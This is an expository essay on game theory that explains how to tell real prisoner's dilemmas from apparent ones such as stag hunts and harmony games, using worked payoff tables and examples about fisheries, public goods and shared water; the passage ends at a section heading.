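# Apparent Collective Action Problems in Which Everyone Gains by Cooperating

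## The simple games that separate a real dilemma from an apparent one

Reference works usually define a collective action problem, or social dilemma, as a situation in which every member of a group would be better off if all cooperated, but they fail to do so because conflicting interests discourage joint action. Overfishing and traffic congestion are common examples. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which each party can either cooperate, by doing its part towards the joint outcome, or defect, by not doing it. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

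Some situations that people mistake for prisoner's dilemmas are only apparent dilemmas, in which no party would gain by defecting while the others cooperate. Everyone still fears betrayal, though, and cooperation can fail, sometimes permanently.

Real and apparent dilemmas can look the same from outside. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) takes up David Hume's example of two neighbours who own a meadow that needs draining. Suppose the meadow is still a bog because neither man has dug. A dry meadow would be worth four days' labour to each of them, and digging half of the ditch would take each man three days. If both dug, each would gain the equivalent of one day's labour. Why has neither started?

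If each half of the ditch would drain half of the meadow, and this is worth two days' work to each neighbour, then a man who digs while the other rests spends three days to gain two. The man who rests gains two days without working, more than the net gain of one day he would get by digging too. Each does better by resting whatever his neighbour does, so neither digs and the meadow stays wet.

If instead half a ditch drains nothing, a man who digs alone loses all three days and his idle neighbour gains nothing. A man whose neighbour digs makes a day's profit by digging too and none by resting, so each would gladly do his half if he expected the other to dig. But if each expects the other to stay at home, both will stay at home. Hume had this case in mind, since he thought it plain to both neighbours that if either failed in his part, they would abandon the whole project.

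The bog, the effort of digging and the gain from working together are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in what would happen if one man dug and the other did not, and that has never happened. If two parties both defect and understand their own interests, an observer can infer that neither wants to cooperate alone. But mutual defection is weak evidence about whether either would defect on a partner who cooperated, because rational players always defect in a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes both defect in the other game too.

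### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Game theorists describe a situation like this by listing the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that stands for how a player ranks an outcome, all things considered. It need not be money, so a table of profits or missiles does not by itself show the payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, pay their experimental subjects in cash but make no claim about how the cash relates to what the subjects value more broadly. Some people cooperate in such experiments even when they are anonymous, will never meet again and would earn more by defecting.

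When two players have the same two choices and the same possible payoffs, four letters are enough to label every payoff. R, S, T and P stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. These names suit the prisoner's dilemma, and writers use them for other games out of habit.

| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R | S |
| You defect | T | P |

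A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. In each column of the table, it is the choice with the larger of the two entries. A choice that is the best reply in both columns is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the other player does.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium, now called a Nash equilibrium, as a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. An outcome can be an equilibrium even if both players would gain by changing together. Nash also pointed out that no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves a player worse off than some alternative whatever the others do. If one of a player's choices dominates all the others, any equilibrium must therefore include it.

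### The prisoner's dilemma

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each of them the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on a firearms charge. A prisoner who stays silent is cooperating with the accomplice, and one who confesses is defecting.

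Matrix 1 ranks the outcomes from 4, the best, to 1, the worst. In each cell Tanya's payoff comes first.

**Matrix 1: prisoner's dilemma**

| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Tanya confesses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 for silence and 4 for confessing. If he confesses, she gets 1 for silence and 2 for confessing. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, and his by the same reasoning. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither prisoner can do better by changing only their own choice. If both are silent, either can go from 3 to 4 by confessing. If only one confesses, the other can go from 1 to 2 by confessing too. If both confess, either would drop from 2 to 1 by switching to silence. Mutual confession is the only equilibrium, although both prisoners prefer mutual silence.

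Any game with T > R > P > S has this shape. The meadow game has it if each half-ditch drains half the meadow, because the payoffs are then 2, 1, 0 and −1 days. Adding two to each gives the numbers in Matrix 1, and adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change anyone's best reply.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion. Tanya does not have to guess what Cinque will do or what he wants. Even if she knew he would stay silent, she would still do better by confessing.

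### The stag hunt

The second game takes its name from a passage in the *Discourse on Inequality*, where Rousseau imagines how the earliest humans worked together. In a deer hunt, each man understood that he should stay faithfully at his post. But if a hare ran past within reach, he chased it without scruple, and once he had caught it, he cared very little that he had made his companions lose their prey. Rousseau put this down to shortsightedness, since he thought early humans did not consider even the next day.

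Rousseau does not say what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, or whether two hunters might chase the same hare. Skyrms specifies these details in his later version of the game. Each hunter chooses between deer and hare. His chance of catching a hare does not depend on what the others do, he has no chance of catching a deer by himself, and a deer is much more valuable than a hare. With two hunters, Skyrms sets the payoff at 4 for hunting deer together, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting deer alone.

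**Matrix 2: stag hunt**

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunter: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the second hunter goes for the stag, the first gets 4 by joining him and 3 by leaving, so he should join. If the second goes for a hare, the first gets 0 at his post and 3 by leaving, so he should leave. Neither choice is dominant. Going round the cells again, a hunter who deserts a joint stag hunt drops from 4 to 3, so nobody deserts and the cell is an equilibrium. A man who is hunting stag alone can move from 0 to 3, so neither of the lopsided cells is stable. When both are hunting hare, a man who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, so that cell is an equilibrium too. (If the hunters may leave the choice to chance, as Nash allowed, there is one more, in which each randomises.)

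Subtracting three from every entry in Matrix 2 gives the payoffs for the meadow in which half a ditch drains nothing. In a stag hunt, R generally exceeds T, P exceeds S, and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. T and P need not be equal. A hare hunter might do slightly better when the other man hunts stag, because he then has the hares to himself, and Skyrms counts that as a stag hunt too. The game is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma.

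In the stag hunt, the reliable messenger could bring about cooperation, because a hunter who is certain that his partner will hunt stag does best to join him. A hunter who is unsure may hunt hare even if he understands the game perfectly, because hunting stag is a risk. How confident he must be before the risk is worth taking depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

Watching a society for longer does not always show which game its members are playing, because both games can end in defection. In a later lecture, *Evolution and the social contract*, Skyrms (2007) considers large populations whose members meet at random in pairs and gradually shift towards whichever choice has been doing best. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over. In a stag hunt, either choice may take over, depending on how many people were cooperating at the start.

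### The harmony game

In the same lecture Skyrms describes an easy problem of cooperation, which he calls Prisoner's Delight and most writers call the harmony game. Two men sit in a rowing boat, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. If one will not row, the other will row them both home. If one does row, the other prefers to row as well, because they will get there faster.

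**Matrix 3: harmony game**

| | Second man rows | Second man rests |
|---|---|---|
| First man rows | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First man rests | 2, 3 − 2 = 1 | 0, 0 |

A man who rows alone gets 1, which is the 3 he would get with help minus 2 for the slower crossing and the extra work. If the second man rows, the first gets 3 for rowing and 2 for resting; if the second rests, the first gets 1 for rowing and 0 for resting. The same is true for the second man, so rowing is dominant for both. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to row, which is also the best outcome for each of them.

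Mutual defection in a harmony game therefore needs a different explanation from mutual defection in a stag hunt. Two hunters who understand the payoffs correctly may still both hunt hare because each doubts that the other will hunt stag. In the harmony game with two men in a drifting boat, each man does better by rowing, whatever he expects the other to do. If both rest, they must be wrong about their own payoffs or failing to act on them.

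Skyrms produces the other two games by changing a few details of the rowing example. If the men sit side by side with one oar each, so that a man rowing alone sends the boat in circles, the game is a stag hunt. If each man has a pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and both are so tired that each would like to get home but prefers not to row whatever the other does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An account that mentioned only two men, a boat and a lake would fit all three games.

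### Deadlock and chicken

People also mistake two other games for prisoner's dilemmas. In deadlock (T > P > R > S), defecting is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so they lose nothing by defecting. Rousseau's hunters would be in roughly this position if they preferred hare to venison. In chicken (T > R > S > P), two drivers head straight for each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who is sure the other will go straight does best to swerve. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves. Neither game is an apparent dilemma, because in both a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates.

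### Temptation and fear

Two differences between payoffs largely separate the real dilemmas from the apparent ones. Temptation is T minus R, the gain from defecting when the other player cooperates. Fear is P minus S, the loss that a player avoids by defecting when the other defects. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, call them greed and fear, while Gächter and colleagues call them temptation and risk. Several authors also divide them by some measure of the spread of payoffs to compare games with different stakes, but this does not change their signs in the games at issue.

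Arefin, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas*, classify games by these signs, assuming that R exceeds P. Deadlock does not meet that condition, and it needs a separate entry in the table because it has the same signs as the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | R above P? | Temptation (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Positive | Positive | Both defect |
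| Stag hunt | Yes | Negative | Positive | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Harmony game | Yes | Negative | Negative | Both cooperate |
| Chicken | Yes | Positive | Negative | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Deadlock | No | Positive | Positive | Both defect |

In Matrix 1, the prisoner's dilemma, temptation and fear are both 1. In Matrix 2, the stag hunt, temptation is −1 and fear is 3, and in Matrix 3 both are −1. Fear is largest in the stag hunt. People can therefore be more afraid of cooperating in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, so strong reluctance to go first is not a sign of temptation.

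Each sign corresponds to a question that an analyst could put to the parties. Would you defect if you were certain that the other side would cooperate? Would you defect if you were certain that it would defect? Players in a prisoner's dilemma would answer yes to both, while players in a stag hunt would answer no to the first and yes to the second. The first answer determines whether the dilemma is real or apparent, but an observer who sees mutual defection learns mainly about the second.

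The signs of temptation and fear also matter for remedies. Suppose an outside authority fines anyone who defects on a cooperator, reducing the payoff of 4 in Matrix 1 to 2. Temptation falls from 1 to −1, and the prisoners are now in a stag hunt. They could cooperate, but because fear is still positive, each will want some assurance about the other before staying silent. If the game had been a stag hunt from the start, the fine would be unnecessary and the prisoners would need only that assurance.

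### Larger groups and wider definitions

The same test applies to groups. Suppose ten villagers each decide whether to put a pound into a fund. A donor multiplies the fund, and all ten villagers share the result equally, including those who gave nothing. Economists call this a public goods game. If the donor triples the fund, each pound returns only 30 pence to the villager who gave it, so keeping it is dominant, even though everyone would end up with three pounds instead of one if all ten gave. As Arefin and colleagues point out, the conflict between individual and group interests disappears once the multiplier exceeds the number of players. If the donor multiplied the fund by eleven, each pound would return £1.10 to its giver, and the villagers would be in a harmony game.

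A group can also be in a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the example of a lake that a single polluter would spoil. If a resident cares more about the lake than about avoiding the trip to the landfill, she has no temptation to dump her rubbish when everyone else has refrained, because she would ruin the lake. She would be tempted if one more can of rubbish made no perceptible difference to the water. The test for an apparent dilemma is therefore whether a lone defector among cooperators would gain by defecting. The absence of that temptation does not make cooperation likely. Hume thought that two neighbours could manage to drain their meadow but a thousand could not, and Skyrms agrees that when success requires everyone, each extra person multiplies the problem of trust.

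Whether a stag hunt counts as a collective action problem depends on the definition. On the usual definition, conflicting interests prevent cooperation, which, read strictly, excludes the stag hunt. Some scholars use wider definitions. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, describe social dilemmas as situations in which individual rationality can lead to poor outcomes for the group. Stark (2010) calls a game a social dilemma if it has an equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. Two men hunting hare are at such an equilibrium, so the stag hunt is a social dilemma by Stark's definition, while the harmony game is not.

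The wider usage seems reasonable, because hunters who fail to cooperate really do lose something, even though their interests don't conflict. Calling their problem "apparent" means only that no one would profit by defecting on a cooperator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics go further and argue that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for problems of cooperation in general, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in it and a problem of that kind would therefore have no solution. Rational prisoners will cooperate only if somebody changes their payoffs or the rules, whereas stag hunters can cooperate without such a change if each comes to expect it of the other.

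## What it means to say that everyone gains by cooperating

The claim that everyone gains by cooperating can mean any of three things. The weakest is that there is a joint gain, meaning that everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P). A joint gain is stable if nobody would do better by defecting while all the others cooperate (T ≤ R). A stable gain is unconditional if each player does best by cooperating whatever the others do.

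| Game | Joint gain | Stable gain | Unconditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | No |
| Chicken | Yes | No | No |
| Stag hunt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmony game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlock | No | No | No |

The two prisoners would jointly gain from staying silent, and their confessing would not be puzzling otherwise. Evidence of a joint gain therefore can't show that a dilemma is only apparent. The evidence must also show that the gain is stable.

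### Conclusions that need a stable gain

*5.2 Co-ordinated contributions*, a text on shared resources from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes two fishermen who each decide whether to put out one boat or two. Each earns 8 if both put out one boat, and 2 if both put out two. If only one of them puts out a single boat, he earns 1 and the other earns 6.

This is a stag hunt because a man who puts out a second boat while his neighbour holds back earns 6 instead of 8. If the second boat were more profitable and he earned 9, the two men would be in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both would still prefer 8 to 2 and the joint gain from cooperating would be the same.

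A writer who has shown only that 8 is better than 2 cannot tell these two cases apart, and some natural conclusions are true in one and false in the other. If the figure is 6, fishermen who agree to put out one boat each have no reason to break the agreement as long as each expects the other to keep it. One man can also safely set an example by going out first with a single boat, since the other will earn more by copying him. If the figure is 9, each does better by breaking the agreement whether or not he expects the other to keep it, as Taylor (1987) notes of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, and a man who sets the example ends up with 1. Fishermen who both put out two boats in this case may understand each other perfectly, so a joint gain does not show that they must distrust or misunderstand each other.

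*The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics* (Runge 1984) comes close to making this mistake. Runge considers N identical users of a pasture or fishery. Each gets a benefit B(y) from his own output y and suffers damage D(Y) that depends on everyone's total output Y. Each user weighs only the damage to himself, so together they produce more than is good for them. Runge correctly points out that this is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because each user's best output depends on how much the others produce, so no level of output is dominant. But Runge then concludes that if each user expects the others to keep to the collectively best level, there is "no reason to suppose that overproduction will occur".

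In Runge's own model, at the collectively best level, the benefit of one more unit to the user who produces it equals the damage it does to all N users. He bears only his own share of that damage, so he gains by producing more. For example, with two herdsmen, B(y) = 12y − y² and D(Y) = Y²/2, each gets 12 if both graze 2 units of cattle and 9 if both graze 3. If one grazes 3 and the other grazes 2, the first gets 14.5 and the second gets 7.5. If 2 and 3 are the only choices, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the men can choose any amount, a herdsman who is sure that his neighbour will stop at 2 does best to graze 3⅓. Runge also has in mind agreements that impose costs on users and keep newcomers out. Such agreements could work, but they would do so by lowering T, which a mere assurance about the neighbour would not do.

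Reading a stable gain as an unconditional one is a smaller mistake. The fishermen with the original payoffs have a stable gain, but they can still lose by holding back, since a fisherman who holds back alone earns 1 when he could have earned 2.

### A public good for four people

With a public good, the kind of gain depends on how much each contribution returns. Suppose each pound given to a common fund returns m pounds to each of n people, including the giver. For each pound he gives, the giver's net gain is m − 1 pounds, whatever the others do, while the group as a whole receives nm pounds.

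As with the villagers' fund, giving is dominant if m is above 1. The dilemma arises if m is between 1/n and 1. If m is below 1/n, the whole group gets back less than a pound for each pound given, so giving is wasteful. For four people, the thresholds are 0.25 and 1. In the table, each person starts with one pound and either keeps it or gives it.

| Return m | All give (R) | You alone keep (T) | You alone give (S) | Nobody gives (P) |
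|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | £4.80 | £4.60 | £1.20 | £1.00 |
| 0.5 | £2.00 | £2.50 | £0.50 | £1.00 |
| 0.2 | £0.80 | £1.60 | £0.20 | £1.00 |

The top row is a harmony game, and the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, the sociologist Heckathorn (1996) calls the harmony game the privileged game, after the economist Mancur Olson's term for groups in this position. He concludes that providing collective goods does not inherently create a dilemma.

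The bottom row has the same order of payoffs as deadlock. Each person would like the others to give, since each pound from someone else brings in 20 pence, but there is no joint gain if everybody gives. Heckathorn calls this the altruist's dilemma, because egoists would all rightly keep their money, whereas people who gave because the others wanted them to would end up poorer. His example is Christmas in one branch of his extended family, where the senior relatives decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for one another. They put the names in a hat, and each adult bought for only one person.

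The lower threshold is easy to forget. Taylor describes an analysis by the political scientist Russell Hardin in which each unit contributed produces a total benefit r for a group of N people. Taylor states that the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever N exceeds r, which in our terms means that m is below 1. But r must also be above 1, or the members would be worse off if they all contributed.

In all three rows, temptation and fear both equal 1 − m, because one person's pound has the same effect however many others have given. A stag hunt needs negative temptation and positive fear, so a public good of this simple kind can never be one. An analyst who models a problem this way therefore rules out a stag hunt before looking at any facts.

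### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

Stag hunts can arise when the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute. Suppose four households have £1 each, and a footbridge would be worth £2 to each household. If the builder needs £4, all four must contribute. If he needs only £3, any three are enough, and a fourth pound is wasted.

| Other households giving | £4 bridge: keep | £4 bridge: give | £3 bridge: keep | £3 bridge: give |
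|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1 | £0 | £1 | £0 |
| One | £1 | £0 | £1 | £0 |
| Two | £1 | £0 | £1 | £2 |
| Three | £1 | £2 | £3 | £2 |

The £4 bridge is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which everybody contributes and one in which nobody does. The FAO text gives protecting a fish breeding ground as a real example, since a single defector can destroy it.

The £3 bridge is harder to classify. If all four households give, each has £2. A household that keeps its pound while the rest give has £3. If nobody gives, each has £1, and a household that gives alone has nothing. These payoffs are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, but keeping the pound is not dominant, because a household does better by giving when exactly two others give. The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, either nobody gives or exactly three households do.

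So universal giving is not stable here, although giving by three households is. The four households also have more between them when three give (£9) than when all four do (£8). Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, makes the same point about voting, where it is rarely best for everyone to turn out. We therefore need to specify which arrangement is supposed to produce a gain before asking whether that gain is stable.

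All four households want the bridge, but each would prefer that the other three pay for it. Hampton (1987), in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, objected to the habit of equating free riding with the prisoner's dilemma. According to the summary in Sollars (2003), *Discussion*, Hampton argued that a good that comes in a single step gives rise to a "battle of the sexes", a game in which the players want to coordinate but disagree about which equilibrium to choose. Sollars reports that Hampton thought players could reach a good outcome more easily in that game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

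The FAO text suggests choosing the contributors by lottery. With the £3 bridge, each household would then have a three in four chance of ending up with £2 and a one in four chance of £3. After the draw, none of the chosen three would benefit from backing out, because the bridge would not be built without them. Without an arrangement like this, whoever can supply the good may gain power over everyone else. On the Thambesi irrigation system in Nepal, the farmers nearest the source can maintain the headworks by themselves, and according to the FAO text this may leave the farmers at the far end in a weak bargaining position on other matters.

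### Sand, false beliefs and outsiders

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand. Eating sand is in almost nobody's interest, so people only need to keep recognizing this. If a person gets 0 for not eating sand and −1 for eating it, whatever anyone else does, then the payoffs for cooperating (R and S) are both 0 and the payoffs for defecting (T and P) are both −1. Each person therefore gains by not eating sand, regardless of what others do.

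Not eating sand is an odd sort of cooperation, because nobody benefits from a stranger's decision not to eat it, whereas each man in the rowing boat did better when the other rowed too. The example still fits Grace's use of "coordination", which covers any process that leads many people to make the same choice when they might have made another. She compares it with avoiding dangerous AI. If building such AI would be bad for the builder even without rivals, then spreading good information might be enough to stop most people, leaving those who are irrational or have unusual values.

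One of Grace's next examples is that people don't wear Victorian clothes in the street. She thinks many would look better in them, but nobody wants to be the only one wearing them. Here each person's payoff does depend on what the others do. If enough people changed at once, the new clothes might be as stable as the old, so this could be a stag hunt in which everyone is hunting hare.

Both examples assume that people know what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a collective action problem by conflicts in what the parties *regard* as their own interest, so people can have such a problem even if each would in fact do best by cooperating. Suppose the four people with the common fund would each get back £1.20 for every pound given, but believe the figure is 50 pence. They will all keep their money. Given this belief, they are in a prisoner's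 dilemma, but any one of them could in fact gain 20 pence per pound by giving, even if no one else did. An accurate account of the fund would solve the problem without fines or promises.

The opposite error can leave everyone better off. If the true return is 50 pence but everyone believes it is £1.20, they all give and finish with £2 each. If an accountant corrected them, they would keep their money and finish with £1 each. People act on what they believe their interests to be, but whether they lose by it depends on their actual interests. A dilemma counts as apparent here only if the gain is stable given people's actual interests.

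Few real gains are certain, but an uncertain gain can still be unconditional. Suppose that the fund pays for drilling a well, and that if the drillers find water, every pound given will be worth £2 to each of the four. With a 60 per cent chance of water, each person's expected return is £1.20 per pound given, so people who care only about the average result have an unconditional gain. If the drillers find no water, the contributors will lose their money, but that would not show that giving had been a mistake. Someone who could not afford to lose a pound might reasonably refuse to give, and the payoffs would have to reflect that.

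Changing the odds of finding water can change the game. At a 25 per cent chance the expected return is 50 pence and the four are in a prisoner's dilemma, while at 10 per cent they would be foolish to drill at all. Two people with identical tastes can therefore disagree about which game they are in because they disagree about how likely they are to find water. In Grace's simple models of a race to build AI, changing the assumed chance of disaster can also change the game.

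"Everyone" in all these definitions means every player. When two bank robbers keep silent, they both gain, though the public does not. Taylor commends John Bowman's history of market organisation in the bituminous coal industry as a study of collective action among capitalists, but coal buyers had little reason to want the owners to succeed.

The choice of players can also decide whether there is a joint gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats climate change as a free-rider problem among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions. But individuals who are now old and rich pass most of the harm from their emissions to the young and the future poor, and would not themselves have been better off if their whole generation had cut back. On that view, they don't have a collective action problem, and the entry describes their situation as worse than one.

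Users can ruin a shared resource without missing a joint gain. Taylor points out that a man with the sole right to hunt whales might still wipe them out. If he discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, £100 next year is worth £90 to him now. If the whales increase by 5 per cent a year, sparing £100 worth of them leaves him with £105 worth next year, which he values at £94.50 now, so he does better by killing them at once. Several hunters who were all this impatient would wipe out the whales together, and none would be worse off by his own reckoning.

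### Sen's distinction and the dispute over the stag hunt

The standard source in economics for the difference between a merely joint gain and a stable one is Sen (1967), *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society should save. It distinguishes two cases that Karbowski (2016), in *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*, describes as often confused. Sen's isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma for any number of players. In the assurance problem, everyone again prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, but a person does best to cooperate if all the others cooperate and to defect otherwise. Hammond points out that the two games differ only in which choice is better for someone when everybody else cooperates.

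Sen's condition for assurance is so strict that, in a group of a thousand, a person who expects even one defection does best to defect too. The FAO text also applies the term "assurance" to goods for which each extra contribution is worth more than the last. Once a critical number of people have joined, everyone else gains by joining, and a few doubters cannot make the scheme fail. An organiser then needs to recruit only that number, rather than persuade everyone beforehand.

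Hammond points out a difficulty with very large groups. If the benefit rises smoothly with the proportion of people who cooperate, one person in a million makes almost no difference, so defecting is likely to remain dominant. To get an assurance problem, he has to assume that the payoff from cooperating jumps when the last person joins. Some goods may work like that, but it is a strong assumption for a large population. Anyone who claims that millions of people are in a stag hunt needs to explain why defecting would make any one of them worse off.

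Writers disagree about whether an assurance problem is a collective action problem. Taylor thinks it isn't. He defines a collective action problem as a situation in which rational individual action can lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. This is close to Stark's definition of a social dilemma, which includes the stag hunt. But Taylor excludes assurance problems because he assumes that rational players will reach an equilibrium if everyone strictly prefers it to all the others.

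The FAO text rejects that assumption. A fisherman may know that his neighbour would rather they both held back, and still fear that the neighbour will put out two boats, because the neighbour may have the same doubts about him. This seems the better view, though how much it matters depends on the payoffs. Each fisherman does best to hold back if he thinks it more than one-third likely that the other will. Skyrms's hunters, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, each need to be more than three-quarters sure that the other will cooperate. Rational strangers therefore seem more likely to cooperate as fishermen than as hunters.

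Other writers count the stag hunt as a collective action problem. According to Taylor, the philosopher Jon Elster offered a strict definition that covered only the prisoner's dilemma and a looser one that still excluded assurance games such as the stag hunt, but then conceded that these games also present collective action problems, though less serious ones. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, calls the stag hunt "still a social dilemma" because distrust can leave everyone worse off. Heckathorn gives the example of a trade union whose members stay away because they believe few others will turn up, which makes the belief true.

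The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines collective action problems by conflicting interests, and calls it a coordination problem when people miss a good outcome only for lack of information. Two friends who agree to meet "at the cathedral" and go to different cathedrals have only a coordination problem. By this definition, the stag hunt is not a collective action problem either, since the hunters' interests do not conflict. But it is a harder case than the missed meeting, because a hunter who doubts his partner can always go after a hare, while neither friend gains anything by going to the wrong cathedral.

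There is also a reason to keep assurance problems within the subject, whatever they are called. Runge's *Institutions and the Free Rider* argues that the one-round prisoner's dilemma helps to explain how institutions break down but not why people set them up. People who would cooperate if they could count on one another have a reason to create and maintain institutions that let them do so.

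## How analysts come to model a shared interest as a conflict

Mutual cooperation is stable only if T, the payoff from defecting while others cooperate, is no larger than R, the payoff when everyone cooperates. Where everyone already defects, neither payoff can be observed, so an analyst has to estimate both. Several common mistakes lead analysts to overestimate T and see a prisoner's dilemma where there is none. Some of the same mistakes can also hide a real conflict.

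### Reading payoffs from behaviour

Suppose an analyst watches the two fishermen in the FAO text each send out two boats every morning for a year, and concludes that each is trying to exploit the other. The analyst has assumed that if one man sent out only one boat, the other would earn more by sending out two than the 8 he would get by also sending out one. The record fits a stag hunt equally well. Another year of the same behaviour would not show which game they are playing, because neither man has ever had a neighbour who sent out only one boat.

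On a morning when one man's second boat is being repaired and his neighbour knows it, the neighbour can leave his own second boat in the harbour, for a payoff of 8, or send it out, for a payoff of T. If he leaves it in the harbour, T is probably below 8.

Cooperation can mislead an observer too. Suppose a second boat would earn 9, but the harbourmaster fines anyone who puts out a second boat while his neighbour holds back. Both men may then hold back for years. An observer who doesn't know about the fine might conclude that they never had a conflict, and recommend abolishing the harbourmaster's post.

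### Leaving out a loss that falls on everyone

Two farms on the coast draw water from the same underground source. Each can cooperate by pumping moderately or defect by pumping heavily. If an analyst counts only this year's crops, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the farms are in a prisoner's dilemma. But heavy pumping can draw seawater into the wells, which would lower each farm's payoff by 3. Including that loss changes the game, and the new game depends on which pumping choices draw the seawater in.

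| What lets the seawater in | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the analyst left out the loss) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Heavy pumping by either farm | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| Heavy pumping by both farms, but not by one | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Chicken |
| Each heavy pumper adds salt that costs both farms 3 | 2 | 3 | −5 | −3 | Harmony game |

If either farm can spoil the water alone, a farmer who pumps heavily while his neighbour pumps moderately ruins his own well and gets 2 instead of 3, so he is no longer tempted to do it. He may still fear that his neighbour will pump heavily, because his own moderation would then leave him with both salt water and a poor crop.

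If the water spoils only when both farms pump heavily, one farm can do so safely as long as the other doesn't, and each would like to be that one. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a CORE Econ textbook chapter, includes a model of this kind for emissions by China and the United States. In the model, the worst outcome for both countries is that neither restricts emissions, which brings a significant risk of human extinction, but each does best if it carries on as usual while the other restricts.

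A dilemma can therefore be real even when everyone dreads the same disaster. For it to be only apparent, a lone defector must also expect to lose more from his own defection than he gains. If the seawater lowered each farm's payoff by only 1, T would still be 4 in the second row of the table, and the farms would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Counting money when the players care about other things

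Now let 5, 3, 1 and 0 be the amounts, in pounds, that two people can win in an experiment. Suppose each would feel guilty about defecting on a partner who had cooperated, and would give up £3 to avoid that guilt.

| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Subtracting the guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has one of 2p + (1 − p), so each player does best to cooperate if p is at least one half. This result depends on how much guilt players feel and which defections they feel guilty about. Guilt worth £1 would lower T only to 4, leaving a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who felt £3 worth of guilt about any defection, even against another defector, would have a P of −2 and cooperate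 whatever the other did.

In *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished *given* payoffs from *effective* payoffs. Given payoffs are what each person gets directly from the situation, considering only their own immediate interests. Effective payoffs, which are the ones people act on, also reflect such things as the other person's welfare, the longer term and each person's own principles. In the example, the given game is a prisoner's dilemma and the effective game is a stag hunt, so an analyst who works from the prize money will expect defection even between two people who trust each other.

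The two players may feel differently. If only one feels guilt, the other still does best to defect. If the guilty player knows this, she does best to defect too, though she would have cooperated with someone like herself. An analyst who assumes the players are alike will be wrong about one of them, whichever game he picks.

Effective payoffs can also involve more conflict than the given ones. Skyrms's hunters get 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting alone. Suppose each man also cares about being ahead, and adds to his payoff half the difference between his catch and the other man's. Hunting hare while the other waits for the deer is then worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, more than the 4 for sharing a deer. Waiting alone is worth −1.5. The stag hunt has become a real prisoner's dilemma, although the catches are the same. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*,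 raise this possibility for great powers. A state that cares mainly about relative power might reject a treaty that benefits both sides if its rival would gain more.

An analyst can also explain any cooperation by assuming enough guilt, and any defection by assuming enough rivalry, so no behaviour could prove these assumptions wrong. The analyst therefore needs separate evidence of the effective payoffs, which could come, for example, from asking the players to rank the four outcomes before they play.

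### Treating a divided group as one player

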